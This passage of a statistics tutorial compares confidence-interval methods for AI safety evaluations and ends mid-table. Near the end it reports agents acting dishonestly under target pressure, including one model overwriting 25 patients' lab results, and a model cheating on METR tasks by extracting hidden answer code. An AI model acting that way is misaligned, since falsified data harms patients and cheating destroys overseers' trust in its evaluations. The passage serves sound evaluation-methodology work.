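In Duffey's environment, policy B's loss is always between −20 and 40. With 1,000 rollouts, the guaranteed interval for its mean loss is the estimate ± 2.6. B's losses have a standard deviation of 18.6, so the usual approximate interval is about ± 1.2. Most evaluators would accept the approximation here, as Chandak and colleagues suggest, but it relies on the sample being large enough.

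### Lopsided intervals within the possible range

Duffey reports bootstrap intervals for both policies' violation probabilities, and they do extend further on one side:

| | Estimate | Duffey's interval | Interval from the textbook formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.07818 | 0.07697 to 0.07916 | 0.07700 to 0.07936 |
| Policy B | 0.02035 | 0.01973 to 0.02089 | 0.01973 to 0.02097 |

This lopsidedness is almost certainly noise. With 200,000 rollouts, the resampled violation probabilities are nearly normally distributed, so a percentile interval from unlimited resamples would match the formula. Duffey's two upper ends are too low by a quarter to a third of a standard error. With 10,000 resamples, a typical error would be about 0.03 standard errors, so Duffey probably used a few hundred resamples at most. The errors are tiny in absolute terms, but both make the policies look slightly safer,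 and the formula would have avoided them with no drawback.

In small samples, an interval's lopsidedness can be real and useful, as with the ten skewed losses in the earlier example. Staying within the possible range is less of an advantage than it sounds, because a percentile interval for a mean also stays within the observed range, which may not contain the true mean. With only three rollouts, a resample consists of three copies of the smallest loss with probability 1/27, or 3.7%. That is more than 2.5%, so the lower end of the 95% percentile interval is the smallest observed loss, and by the same argument the upper end is the largest. If the losses come from a continuous, symmetric distribution, all three are on the same side of the true mean a quarter of the time, so the nominal 95% interval covers the true mean exactly 75% of the time.

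The violation probability has a similar problem at much larger sample sizes. With 100 rollouts of B, the percentile interval contains the true probability about 87% of the time, based on the binomial probability of each possible number of violations. Nearly all the misses occur when an evaluation has no violations, because the interval is then zero to zero and B looks perfectly safe.

Anglin finds the same weakness in simulations with 10 to 250 observations and true proportions from 0.5 to 0.95. The percentile bootstrap and the textbook formula were the least accurate of the methods compared, and their coverage was sometimes far below 95%. One of Anglin's proposed remedies is to add an invented success and an invented failure to the data before resampling. For B, this means adding one violation and one harmless rollout to the 100 real ones. If none of the real rollouts violated the constraint,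 the interval would run from zero to 2.9% and include the true value.

Interval formulas for proportions also solve the problem, and some researchers who otherwise use the bootstrap switch to them for this or a similar reason. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses 50,000 bootstrap resamples of 50 training runs to compute intervals for means, but uses Wilson intervals for probabilities. If none of the 50 runs succeeds, the Wilson interval for the probability of success is 0% to 7.1%.

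### The cost of new rollouts

Agarwal and colleagues considered resampling the only practical option for most researchers. Their study needed 18,200 training runs and between 2,400 and 3,600 days of GPU time, while 50,000 resamples of the stored scores take very little compute. Resampling may also be the only option for a field study, because the data can be impossible to collect again.

A simulator can be run again, sometimes with very little compute. Duffey's environment needs at most one random draw per step, so 200,000 rollouts of 20 steps take no more than 4 million draws. Drawing 10,000 ordinary resamples of 200,000 losses takes 2 billion. With that many draws, Duffey could have repeated the whole evaluation 500 times. Most simulators of interest need far more compute than this one, especially if each step calls a large language model, but the evaluator should compare the compute needed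 for rerunning the simulator and for resampling before deciding.

An evaluator can also use fresh rollouts to test the bootstrap itself. If the evaluator runs 100 separate batches of 1,000 rollouts, the pooled estimate from all 100,000 is much more accurate than an estimate from any one batch, so it can stand in for the true value, as the 200 training runs did for DER. The evaluator then computes a bootstrap interval from each batch and counts how many contain the pooled estimate. If the true coverage is 95%, the observed percentage will usually be within about four percentage points of it. This is precise enough to detect an interval with 80% coverage, but the test cannot account for a disaster too rare to appear in any of the batches.

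### Batching

A cheaper method uses the variation between batches to build the interval directly. The evaluator divides the N rollouts into K batches of equal size, computes the estimate Tᵢ from each, and takes the average T̄ of the K estimates. The interval is

T̄ ± t(K − 1) × S / √K, where S² = Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)² / (K − 1)

and t(K − 1) is the same kind of multiplier as in the cheap bootstrap, here with K − 1 degrees of freedom. For ten batches it is 2.26. This is the textbook interval for a mean, with each batch estimate treated as one observation. Batching needs no formula for the variance of the estimate and no resampling. It does require the batch estimates to be roughly normal, so it is no cure for extremely heavy tails.

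With ten batches of 1,000 rollouts, the interval for A's CVaR would be about ± 0.45 on average. If the evaluator knew the exact standard error, it would be ± 0.39. The first interval is wider because the standard error has to be estimated from only ten batches.

Small batches also tend to give CVaR estimates that are too low. With a batch of 100 rollouts, the CVaR estimate is the average of the five largest losses. If the batch contains too few early switches, some of those five are milder losses, which lower the average. An excess of early switches raises it by less, because only five losses count. The expected estimate from 100 rollouts of A is 46.68, 0.74 below the true CVaR of 47.41. With 1,000 rollouts, it is only about 0.04 too low.

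Averaging more batches narrows the interval but doesn't remove this bias. With 100 batches of 100 rollouts, the standard error of the average falls to about a quarter of a point, and the interval usually lies entirely below the true CVaR. *Higher-Order Coverage Errors of Batching Methods via Edgeworth Expansions on t-Statistics* (He and Lam, 2021) shows that the coverage of batching can fall to zero if the batch size stays fixed while the number of batches grows.

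They also analyze two variants that reduce the problem. Sectioning replaces T̄ with the estimate T from all N rollouts, both as the center of the interval and in the formula for S. This removes most of the bias from the center, but the batch estimates are still biased, so with many small batches the coverage remains wrong. The sectioned jackknife replaces each batch estimate Tᵢ with

Jᵢ = K × T − (K − 1) × T₍₋ᵢ₎

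where T₍₋ᵢ₎ is the estimate from all rollouts except those in batch i. If the bias of an estimate is b/N for some constant b, then K × T has a bias of Kb/N. T₍₋ᵢ₎ uses only N(K − 1)/K rollouts, so (K − 1) × T₍₋ᵢ₎ also has a bias of Kb/N, and the two cancel. He and Lam find that the sectioned jackknife has the best coverage when there are many batches, but that no variant is always best. With a fixed total number of rollouts, the coverage error tends to grow with the number of batches, so a few large batches are generally safer than many small ones.

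An evaluator can also use batching to check a bootstrap interval. S/√K and the bootstrap standard error estimate the same quantity, so they should be similar. With ten batches, S has a random error of about 24%, so a difference of that size means little. If one is twice the other, the evaluator should look for a cause, such as rollouts that are not independent or an estimate that depends on a few extreme losses.

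### Which reasons hold for which measure

The cost argument depends on the simulator. The other three depend on what the evaluator wants to estimate:

| | One procedure is enough | No assumed distribution | Lopsided and within range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | True, but a formula is just as easy | True, but also true of the formula | Helps a little with skewed losses |
| Violation probability | False when violations are rare | Irrelevant, because the count is binomial | Within range, but can shrink to a single point |
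| CVaR | True only with many rollouts in the worst 5% | True, if the losses are not too heavy-tailed | Can never extend above the largest observed loss |
| Composite score | Usually true | True, if the score does not depend on a few rollouts | Useful, because a formula is often unavailable |

The case for the bootstrap is strongest for composite scores and weakest for violation probabilities, where it ignores the one distribution the evaluator knows. For mean losses, the bootstrap is reasonable but not necessary. For CVaR, the number of rollouts in the tail and how heavy that tail is matter more than the method's convenience.

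## When a formula is appropriate instead of resampling

For a mean loss, the standard formula and the bootstrap give almost the same interval in any sample large enough for either to work. For a violation probability, formulas made for proportions are more accurate than the bootstrap, especially when violations are rare.

### The central limit theorem interval

The asymptotic interval for a mean loss is

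L̄ ± 1.96 × s / √N

where L̄ is the average of the N observed losses and s is their standard deviation, so s/√N is the standard error. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent draws is approximately normal even if the draws themselves are not, and a normal variable lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. In small samples, a slightly larger multiplier from the t distribution allows for the uncertainty in s. With 30 rollouts it is 2.05.

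The interval needs independent rollouts, losses with finite variance, and enough rollouts for the skewness of the losses.

Confidence intervals that assume independence can miss the true value far too often when observations are dependent. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, scored a small language model on sets of 100 grade-school math problems, where one template can generate many variants of a problem. When each problem came from a different template, intervals that assumed independence contained the true score 99% of the time. (This is above 95% because each set used up a good part of a limited pool.) When the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each, the intervals were about as wide but contained the true score 51% of the time. Resampling individual problems would not have helped, because it also assumes independence. Clustered standard errors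 are one remedy.

A loss with an upper and a lower limit, as in Duffey's environment, always has finite variance. A loss without limits, such as financial damage, may have infinite variance, and then both the formula and the ordinary bootstrap fail.

Skewness determines how many rollouts are enough. It is the average cubed distance from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is 0 for a symmetric distribution and 2 for an exponential one. To a first approximation, the share of evaluations in which the interval lies entirely below the true mean is

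2.5% + 8.5% × skewness / √N

and the share in which it lies entirely above is 2.5% minus the same amount. Policy B's losses have a skewness of 1.4. With 100 rollouts, the interval for B's mean loss is therefore too low about 3.7% of the time and too high about 1.3% of the time. With 1,000 rollouts the figures are 2.9% and 2.1%. To meet Hesterberg's standard of an error of at most a quarter of a percentage point on each side, an evaluator would need about 2,300 rollouts of B.

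### Why the bootstrap gives nearly the same answer

The bootstrap standard error of a mean is s/√N multiplied by √((N − 1)/N), which is close to 1 when N is large. Each resample mean is an average of N independent draws, so by the central limit theorem the resample means are approximately normal, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are close to L̄ ± 1.96 standard errors.

The remaining difference comes from skewness. With 1,000 typical rollouts of B, the formula gives the estimate ± 1.16, and both ends of the percentile interval are about 0.01 higher. With 10,000 resamples, each end has a random error of about 0.016, so the evaluator could not detect this shift from one run of the bootstrap.

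The formula uses no random seed. An evaluator with a rough value for the standard deviation can also use it to calculate in advance how many rollouts are needed. For an interval of ± 0.5 around B's mean loss, the number of rollouts is (1.96 × 18.6 / 0.5)², or about 5,300.

### Differences between two policies

The same formula gives an interval for the difference between two means. When two language models have answered the same questions, Miller (*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, 2024) recommends subtracting their scores question by question. Both models tend to score low on the same questions, so subtracting cancels much of the variation.

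For simulated policies, the equivalent is to run both in the same circumstances, which Duffey recommends where possible. In Duffey's environment, both policies would then face any switch at the same step. A's loss is 4 below B's if there is no switch, and 10 − 0.2k above B's if the switch comes after k normal steps. This difference has a standard deviation of 5.8, compared with 30.4 for the difference between two separate rollouts, so a paired evaluation needs about 1/27 as many rollouts for the same precision.

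With 200,000 rollouts per policy, the interval for the difference in mean utility would be ± 0.025 with pairing and ± 0.13 without. Duffey's estimated means differ by 0.121, and the true means differ by 0.066. This error of 0.055 is ordinary for separate runs but more than four standard errors for paired ones, so Duffey probably ran the two policies separately. If so, the interval for the difference includes zero, and the 200,000 rollouts per policy could not establish which policy has the higher expected utility, although the same number of paired rollouts would have.

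### The dispute over language-model tests

Researchers have debated formulas versus resampling mainly for language-model tests, where a score is usually the share of questions a model answers correctly. Estimating that share is statistically the same problem as estimating a violation probability.

Miller treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger unseen population, and recommends using the central limit theorem to calculate a confidence interval for the average score. Some evaluation software, including OpenAI's, bootstraps the standard error instead. Miller considers this unnecessary "unless a complicated sampling scheme or estimator is being used", because the theorem applies to any score with finite variance if there are many questions.

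He also points out a common mistake with the formula. When every score is 0 or 1, the standard error simplifies to √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N), where p̂ is the observed share of 1s. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models used this version even for scores that can fall between 0 and 1. This makes the confidence interval too wide, because for a given mean, scores in that range have the largest variance when each one is either 0 or 1.

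Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many newer tests are too small for the central limit theorem (CLT). Expert questions are expensive to write, and some widely used tests have only 15 or 75. In their main simulation, they drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, then generated 200 test results for each rate with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They computed intervals from every result, using 10,000 resamples for the bootstrap.

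With 100 questions, the 95% formula intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 50% more often than they should. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true rate much less often than their stated level. The Wilson interval did well, as did a Bayesian interval with a prior that treats every success rate as equally plausible. On real results from a 20-question test of tool use, some formula intervals extended beyond 100% and others had zero width.

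The simulation's design favors the Bayesian interval because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumes. This guarantees that the interval's average coverage matches its stated level. They also tested other distributions and fixed rates of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. In these tests, the Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide in small samples, but their coverage generally did not fall below the formula's.

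The 92.5% is also an average over all possible rates, and coverage varies widely among them. Calculated from the binomial probabilities, the formula's coverage with 100 questions is 94% if the true rate is 50%, but 87% if it is 2%. Evaluators of violation probabilities usually work with low rates like 2%, where the criticism is strongest.

The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the formula is usually sufficient when its assumptions hold, and they deliberately don't name an exact sample size at which it becomes safe. They argue that better methods are just as easy to use and no worse in large samples. For proportions they are right, and there is little reason to use the textbook formula at all. But they tested it on right-or-wrong answers, so the "few hundred datapoints" in their full title offers little guidance on losses that vary continuously,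 for which skewness is a better guide than a fixed sample size.

Neither side recommends the bootstrap for a simple average. Miller finds it superfluous and Bowyer and colleagues find it inaccurate.

They also tested F1, one of the scores for which the bootstrap seemed most useful. F1 does have a large-sample standard error, although few people use it:

√( F1 × (1 − F1) × (2 − F1) / (2TP + FP + FN) )

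where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. In their simulations, bootstrap intervals for F1 contained the true value too rarely, while Bayesian intervals were close to their label. The bootstrap is therefore a weaker default for composite scores than its convenience suggests, at least with small test sets.

### Guidance from 2026

More recent work on small evaluations mostly supports Bowyer and colleagues. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared methods in simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 items and warns against bootstrap intervals. Arawjo's software, evalstats, chooses a method based on the data type and sample size, and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. According to Arawjo, proposed guidelines from the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the US standards agency NIST call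 for confidence intervals, but such guidelines often do not specify a method.

Arawjo also found that the Bayesian method Bowyer and colleagues propose for comparing two models on the same questions deteriorates beyond about 125 questions. A likely reason is that the method draws 10,000 candidate values at random and weights each by how well it fits the data. With more data, fewer candidates fit, and the interval depends on a handful of them. More candidates or a better way of choosing them should help.

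*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which evaluates AI agents that operate a computer, reports the most extreme failure of the textbook formula. With three runs per task configuration, the usual number in that field, the formula's coverage is 25%. An agent often succeeds nearly every time or fails nearly every time on a given configuration, so all three runs tend to have the same outcome. The observed success rate is then 0 or 1, and the formula's interval has no width. Wilson intervals have close to 95% coverage even with a single run because they are very wide. The Wilson interval for the success rate is 0% to 56% after three failures in three runs, and 0% to 79% after one failure in one run.

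Another evaluation tool, *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), uses Wilson intervals for proportions and offers percentile and BCa bootstrap intervals for other scores. Its documentation describes formulas as faster than the bootstrap but dependent on distributional assumptions. That is generally true, but a proportion from independent observations needs no such assumption.

### A resampled violation count is binomial

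Suppose x of N rollouts violate the constraint. Each draw in a resample picks a violation with probability x/N, and the draws are independent, so the number of violations in a resample exactly follows a binomial distribution. Statistical packages can compute the percentiles of this distribution directly, while simulating 10,000 resamples only approximates them with random error.

Duffey's published interval for policy A is probably an example. Its upper end is slightly too low, with about 5.1% of the exact bootstrap distribution above it instead of the intended 2.5%. The binomial calculation would have avoided this error.

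### Rare violations

The textbook formula and the percentile bootstrap both do badly when violations are rare, because a variable that is nearly always 0 and occasionally 1 is extremely skewed. When the violation probability p is small, the skewness is about 1/√p. B's violations have p = 0.02 and a skewness of 6.9, compared with 1.4 for B's losses.

Putting 1/√p into the earlier approximation gives an error on each side of roughly 8.5%/√(Np), where Np is the expected number of violations. With two expected violations, the formula is therefore about as inaccurate for 100 rollouts as for 100,000. Duffey permits the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals "at modest N", but the number of violations is a better criterion than N.

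**The Wilson interval** fixes the formula's main defect, which is that it calculates the standard error from the observed rate. If the observed rate is zero, so is the standard error. Wilson's method instead tries each possible value of p and calculates the standard error which that value would imply. It keeps every p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

For example, with no violations in 100 rollouts, a true probability of 0.03 would imply a standard error of 0.017. The observed rate of zero is 1.8 standard errors away, so 0.03 stays in the interval. Solving the inequality for p gives the two ends:

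( p̂ + z²/2N ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/4N² ) ) / (1 + z²/N), with z = 1.96

This interval is centered on the violation rate after adding about four imaginary rollouts, half of them violations. Anglin also describes a simplified version, the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two violations and two harmless rollouts, then applies the textbook formula. It is easy to calculate by hand, but with no violations in 100 rollouts it runs from −0.007 to 0.046. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes an author checklist that warns against error bars that extend to impossible values, such as the negative rate here.

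**The Clopper–Pearson interval** uses the binomial distribution without a normal approximation. Its upper end is the value of p at which x or fewer violations would have a probability of 2.5%. Its lower end is the value at which x or more would have a probability of 2.5%, or zero if x is zero. Coverage is at least 95% for every true probability and every number of rollouts, and is usually higher because the number of violations must be a whole number.

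The methods compare as follows for three sets of results. The last is the aircraft example from the first section.

| Violations | Textbook formula | Percentile bootstrap | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 100 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.037 | 0 to 0.036 |
| 2 in 100 | −0.007 to 0.047 | 0 to 0.050 | 0.006 to 0.070 | 0.002 to 0.070 |
| 3 in 10,000 | −0.00004 to 0.00064 | 0 to 0.00070 | 0.00010 to 0.00088 | 0.00006 to 0.00088 |

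The binomial probabilities also give the exact coverage of each method for a given true violation probability:

| | Textbook formula | Percentile bootstrap | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.02, 100 rollouts | 87% | 87% | 95% | 98% |
| p = 0.001, 1,000 rollouts | 63% | 63% | 92% | 98% |

The Wilson interval's 92% coverage is less of a problem than it looks because its misses all overstate the policy's risk. They occur when an evaluation happens to contain three or more violations, which puts the entire interval above the true probability. When the textbook and bootstrap intervals miss, they mostly understate the risk.

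Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson to Clopper–Pearson, which they consider too wide. For rare violations, however, most of the extra width is at the lower end, and the upper ends are almost identical. An institution that approves policies by comparing the upper end with a limit can use either, but Clopper–Pearson has a guarantee that the institution can cite if someone challenges a decision.

### When no violations occur

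If a policy has a true violation probability of 0.001, 1,000 rollouts contain no violation 37% of the time (0.999^1000), which is why the percentile interval's coverage in the table above is only 63%.

When N rollouts produce no violations, a formula gives a more useful upper limit than zero. If each rollout violates the constraint with probability p, the probability of no violations is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.025 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.025^(1/N), the upper end of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. For N = 100, the limit is 0.036, so zero violations in 100 rollouts are compatible with a policy that breaks the constraint about once in every 28 rollouts.

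An approval decision often needs only an upper limit, and then the whole 5% error can go on that side. Setting (1 − p)^N equal to 0.05 gives approximately

p = 3/N

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.00. This is the rule of three. With 100 rollouts and no violations, the one-sided 95% limit is 0.03. To show that a violation probability is below 0.001, an evaluator needs about 3,000 rollouts without a single violation.

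The limit rises to about 4.7/N if one violation occurs and about 6.3/N if two occur. The evaluator must choose N before starting. Someone who plans 3,000 rollouts, sees one violation and extends the evaluation to 4,750 has given the policy a second chance to pass, so the stated 95% confidence level no longer holds.

The zero-violation test can also reject good policies. Suppose the limit on violation probability is 0.001 and a policy's true probability is half that, 0.0005. The policy has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 rollouts without a violation. A larger evaluation that tolerates a few violations would give it a better chance of passing, with the same protection against approving a bad policy.

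*Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (Maiorano, 2026) reports bootstrap intervals for eight combinations of data set and matching method, and seven of them are zero to zero. The study used language models to simulate people having trouble with an app. The intervals are for an overlap score between 0 and 1, one of the study's measures of how well the simulated complaints matched real app reviews and similar texts.

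The score is not a violation rate, so the binomial argument does not apply, but the intervals still need an explanation. Four of the seven belong to estimates of 0.003 or less, which Maiorano describes as stable at zero. The other three belong to estimates of 0.119, 0.087 and 0.128, which are far outside their intervals. Maiorano concludes that these estimates are unstable under resampling. But an unstable estimate should produce a wide interval, and all 50 resamples gave a score of zero for each of the three. It seems more likely that the resampling code calculated something different from the original estimate. Either way, an interval with no width is a reason to check the method before drawing any conclusion about precision.

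### A binomial interval for VaR

The binomial distribution also gives an interval for VaR, without resampling or any assumption about the shape of the loss distribution. If losses vary continuously, each loss exceeds VaR with probability 0.05 by definition. With 1,000 rollouts, the number of losses above the true VaR is therefore binomial with a mean of 50, and it is between 37 and 64 in about 96% of evaluations. In those evaluations, the true VaR lies between the 65th and 37th largest observed losses, so those two losses form an interval with about 96% coverage.

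Coverage is no lower when many rollouts share the same loss, as in Duffey's environment. The method needs enough rollouts to have losses on both sides of VaR. With 50 rollouts, there is an 8% chance that no loss exceeds VaR, so even the largest observed loss is not a safe upper end for the interval.

CVaR depends on how large the worst losses are as well as how many there are, so the same method does not work for it. CVaR has its own standard error formula, which has stricter conditions.

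### Choosing an interval

All the entries below assume independent rollouts. If the rollouts come in clusters, the evaluator needs clustered standard errors or has to resample whole clusters.

| Metric | Conditions | Suitable interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | Finite variance, and enough rollouts for the skewness | Estimate ± 1.96 standard errors |
| Mean loss | Finite variance, but too few rollouts for the skewness | Studentized bootstrap |
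| Difference in mean loss between two policies | Both policies run in the same circumstances | The formula for a mean, applied to the paired differences |
| Violation probability | Any number of violations | Wilson, or Clopper–Pearson if guaranteed coverage matters |
| Violation probability, upper limit only | No violations observed | 3/N |
| VaR | Enough rollouts for losses on both sides of it | Two ranked losses chosen from the binomial distribution |
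| CVaR | Finite variance and many rollouts in the worst 5% | Standard error formula or bootstrap |
| F1 and similar scores | Large samples | Percentile bootstrap |
| F1 and similar scores | Small samples or very high scores | Bayesian interval, or a bootstrap with added pseudo-observations |

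## Which sources of variation an interval covers

A bootstrap interval covers only the variation that the resampling reproduces. Anything that stays the same in every resample, such as the judge or the simulator, adds nothing to the interval's width, however doubtful its accuracy. Most of the intervals described so far assume that the rollouts are independent, that the simulator is accurate, and that every rollout is scored correctly, but real evaluations rarely meet all three conditions.

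Duffey therefore requires every result to state which components vary at random and which the evaluator holds fixed.

### Five sources of variation

**Scenarios** are often the largest source of variation. A benchmark described below includes two scenarios in which an AI agent must check experimental data against statistical thresholds and write a report. The tasks are nearly identical, but agents behaved dishonestly in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal and in 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal.

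**Repeated runs** of one scenario differ if the policy or the environment makes random choices. A language model can pass a scenario in one run and fail it in the next.

**Judge scores** depend on who or what does the scoring. Many evaluations now use language models as judges.

**Training** results also vary by chance, as in the Atari experiments. An institution that approves one finished policy can ignore this variation, but its interval no longer applies if the developer retrains the policy.

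**The simulator** may have the wrong settings or leave out something important. This error affects every rollout in the same direction.

Each source needs its own treatment:

| Source | How to include it in the interval |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | Resample whole scenarios |
| Repeated runs | Keep each scenario's runs together when resampling |
| Judge scores | Check some scores by hand and resample the checked rollouts |
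| Training | Train several policies and resample them |
| Simulator settings | Resample the data behind the settings and rerun the simulator |
| Simulator structure | No resampling method; compare with other simulators or with reality |

### Effective sample size

Suppose an evaluator runs a policy 25 times in each of 40 scenarios. Let σ² be the variance of the loss over all rollouts, and let ρ be the correlation between two rollouts of the same scenario. This correlation is also the share of the variance that comes from differences between scenarios. The average of all 1,000 losses has a variance of

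σ² × ( ρ/40 + (1 − ρ)/1000 )

because the differences between scenarios average out over only 40 draws. If ρ is 0.5, the bracket is 0.0125 + 0.0005 = 0.013. The average of n independent rollouts has a variance of σ²/n, so these 1,000 rollouts contain as much information as 1/0.013, or about 77, independent ones. For K scenarios with m runs each, the general formula is

effective sample size = K × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

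An interval that treats the 1,000 rollouts as independent is too narrow by a factor of √13, or about 3.6. For a violation probability of 20%, the interval would be ±2.5 percentage points instead of ±8.9, and it would contain the true value only about 41% of the time.

Extra runs of the same scenarios add little to the effective sample size, which is 40 with one run per scenario, 67 with five and 77 with 25, and can never exceed 80. Running a thousand different scenarios once each would give an effective sample size of 1,000. If the simulator can easily generate new scenarios, the evaluator should usually run each one once. Duffey's environment is the extreme case because both policies are deterministic. A repeated scenario always produces the same loss, so ρ is 1 and 25 runs of each scenario give no more information than one.

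### The cluster bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap accounts for the correlation without an estimate of ρ. In the example it works as follows:

1. Group the rollouts by scenario.
2. Draw 40 scenarios at random from the 40, with replacement.
3. Take all 25 rollouts of each scenario drawn. A scenario drawn twice contributes its rollouts twice.
4. Compute the estimate from the resulting 1,000 losses.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for example 10,000 times, and take the percentiles.

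A hierarchical bootstrap also resamples within each scenario. In step 3, it draws 25 rollouts with replacement from the 25 available. If the data have more levels, it resamples each level in turn, starting at the top.

For a mean, drawing the runs again counts the variation between them almost twice. The scenario averages already differ partly because each comes from a limited number of runs, and step 2 reproduces those differences. The resulting interval is too wide, which is at least a cautious error. In the example, the standard error is less than 1% too large. With only two runs per scenario, it would be about 7% too large. If the scenarios did not differ at all, 25 runs of each would make it almost 40% too large.

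Both methods need enough clusters. For a mean with equal numbers of runs per scenario, the cluster bootstrap is the same as an ordinary bootstrap of the scenario averages, so 1,000 rollouts from five scenarios behave like a sample of five. The calculated coverage of a percentile interval is about 85% for five normal observations, 93% for 20, and 94% for 40. Skewed scenario averages make coverage worse.

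Resampling five scenarios can produce only 126 different resamples. If violations occur in just one of the five, about a third of the resamples drawn will contain no violations.

For a mean, the evaluator can instead compute a t interval from the scenario averages, as in batching. With five scenarios, the multiplier is 2.78. The t interval corrects the width, but it still cannot account for kinds of scenarios the evaluator didn't include.

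### A benchmark for constraint violations

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) uses a cluster bootstrap for a quantity close to Duffey's violation probability. Each of its 40 scenarios pressures an AI agent to reach a target that is difficult or impossible to reach honestly. In one, the agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify. One model overwrote the lab results of the other 25.

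Every scenario has two versions. One orders the agent to reach a target, and the other only describes what depends on the target. Each of 12 language models runs once in each version of every scenario, for a total of 80 runs per model, minus a few lost to technical errors. A panel of language models rates each run from 0 to 5 for misconduct, and a median rating of 3 or more counts as a violation.

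To compute the intervals, Li and colleagues draw 40 scenarios with replacement 10,000 times. They keep the two runs of each scenario together because the versions of a scenario share most of their content.

In the published counts, GPT-5.5 committed violations in 17 of its 80 runs, or 21.2%. It did so in both versions of 6 scenarios, one version of 5, and neither version of 29. These counts imply a correlation of about 0.63 between the two versions, so the 80 runs carry about as much information as 49 independent ones. The published interval is 10.0% to 33.8%, wider than the 12% to 30% that the textbook formula would give for 80 independent runs.

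Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations, so its percentile interval is zero to zero. Li and colleagues add a Clopper–Pearson upper limit of 8.8%, based on 40 scenarios without a violation. If they had treated the 80 runs as independent, the limit would have been 4.5%. The 8.8% limit applies to a slightly different quantity, the chance that a new scenario leads to a violation in at least one of its versions.

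Comparing two models requires an interval for the difference between their rates. Grok 4.20 has a violation rate of 62.8% (interval 48.7% to 76.2%), and Qwen3.6-27B has a rate of 43.8% (interval 30.0% to 57.5%). Both models faced the same scenarios and tend to do worse in the same ones, so Li and colleagues draw one set of scenarios for each resample, compute both rates from it, and record the difference. The interval for this difference runs from 5.2 to 32.9 percentage points, which excludes zero even though the two models' own intervals overlap. Resampling the models separately would have given an interval from just below zero to about 39 points.

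This evidence is a little weaker than it looks because Li and colleagues chose which models to compare after seeing the results. They disclose this but do not correct for all 66 possible pairs. If all 12 models were equally safe, about three of the 66 intervals would exclude zero by chance. Vincent and colleagues describe the same problem when an evaluator picks the best of several policies by its risk bound, and they adjust the bound for the number of candidates.

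### Common random numbers

In a simulator, the evaluator can pair rollouts by giving both policies the same random draws, a technique called common random numbers. The bootstrap then has to keep each pair together when resampling.

To compare policies A and B on the same scenarios, a paired bootstrap draws rollout numbers with replacement, takes both policies' losses for each number, and computes the difference in mean loss, violation probability or CVaR. Resampling each policy separately would often combine unlucky scenarios for A with lucky ones for B, even though both policies faced the same scenarios. With 1,000 paired rollouts in Duffey's environment, the interval for the difference in mean loss is ± 0.36 with paired resampling and ± 1.88 with separate resampling, which loses nearly all the benefit of the pairing.

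Starting both policies from the same random seed may not give them the same random events. If one policy takes an extra action that needs a random draw, all later draws shift by one, and the events differ from then on. Using a separate stream of random numbers for each kind of event largely avoids this.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI capabilities, proposed the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs.

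The estimate comes from a fitted curve. METR (2026) models the probability of success on a task of length t as

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The test suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and models typically attempt each task six to eight times.

METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap. For each resample, it draws families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. It recalculates the weights, which limit the influence of large families, and refits the curve. The spread of the fitted values of h gives the interval. According to METR (2026), the whole analysis takes about 300,000 curve fits, mostly for these intervals.

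The number of tasks affects the precision of an estimate much more than the number of attempts per task. METR's online tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This implies a correlation of at least two-thirds between attempts at the same task, so six attempts at one task give no more information than about 1.4 independent attempts.

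Long tasks are especially scarce. When METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, it raised the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and the intervals for recent models became narrower. But no task takes more than 30 hours. If a model completes most of the long tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate where its success rate drops to half, and h depends on extrapolating the curve beyond the data.

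A small change in the curve can then change h greatly. Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of eight-hour tasks. The formula gives h = 8 × (7/3)^(1/β) hours, which is 33 hours if β is 0.6, 135 hours if β is 0.3, and about 2,300 hours if β is 0.15. A resample that omits a few failures on long tasks can produce a shallow curve, so the upper end of the interval is much less certain than the lower end.

METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker on 8 May 2026, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The tracker has since carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

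The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more extreme. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores such attempts:

| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
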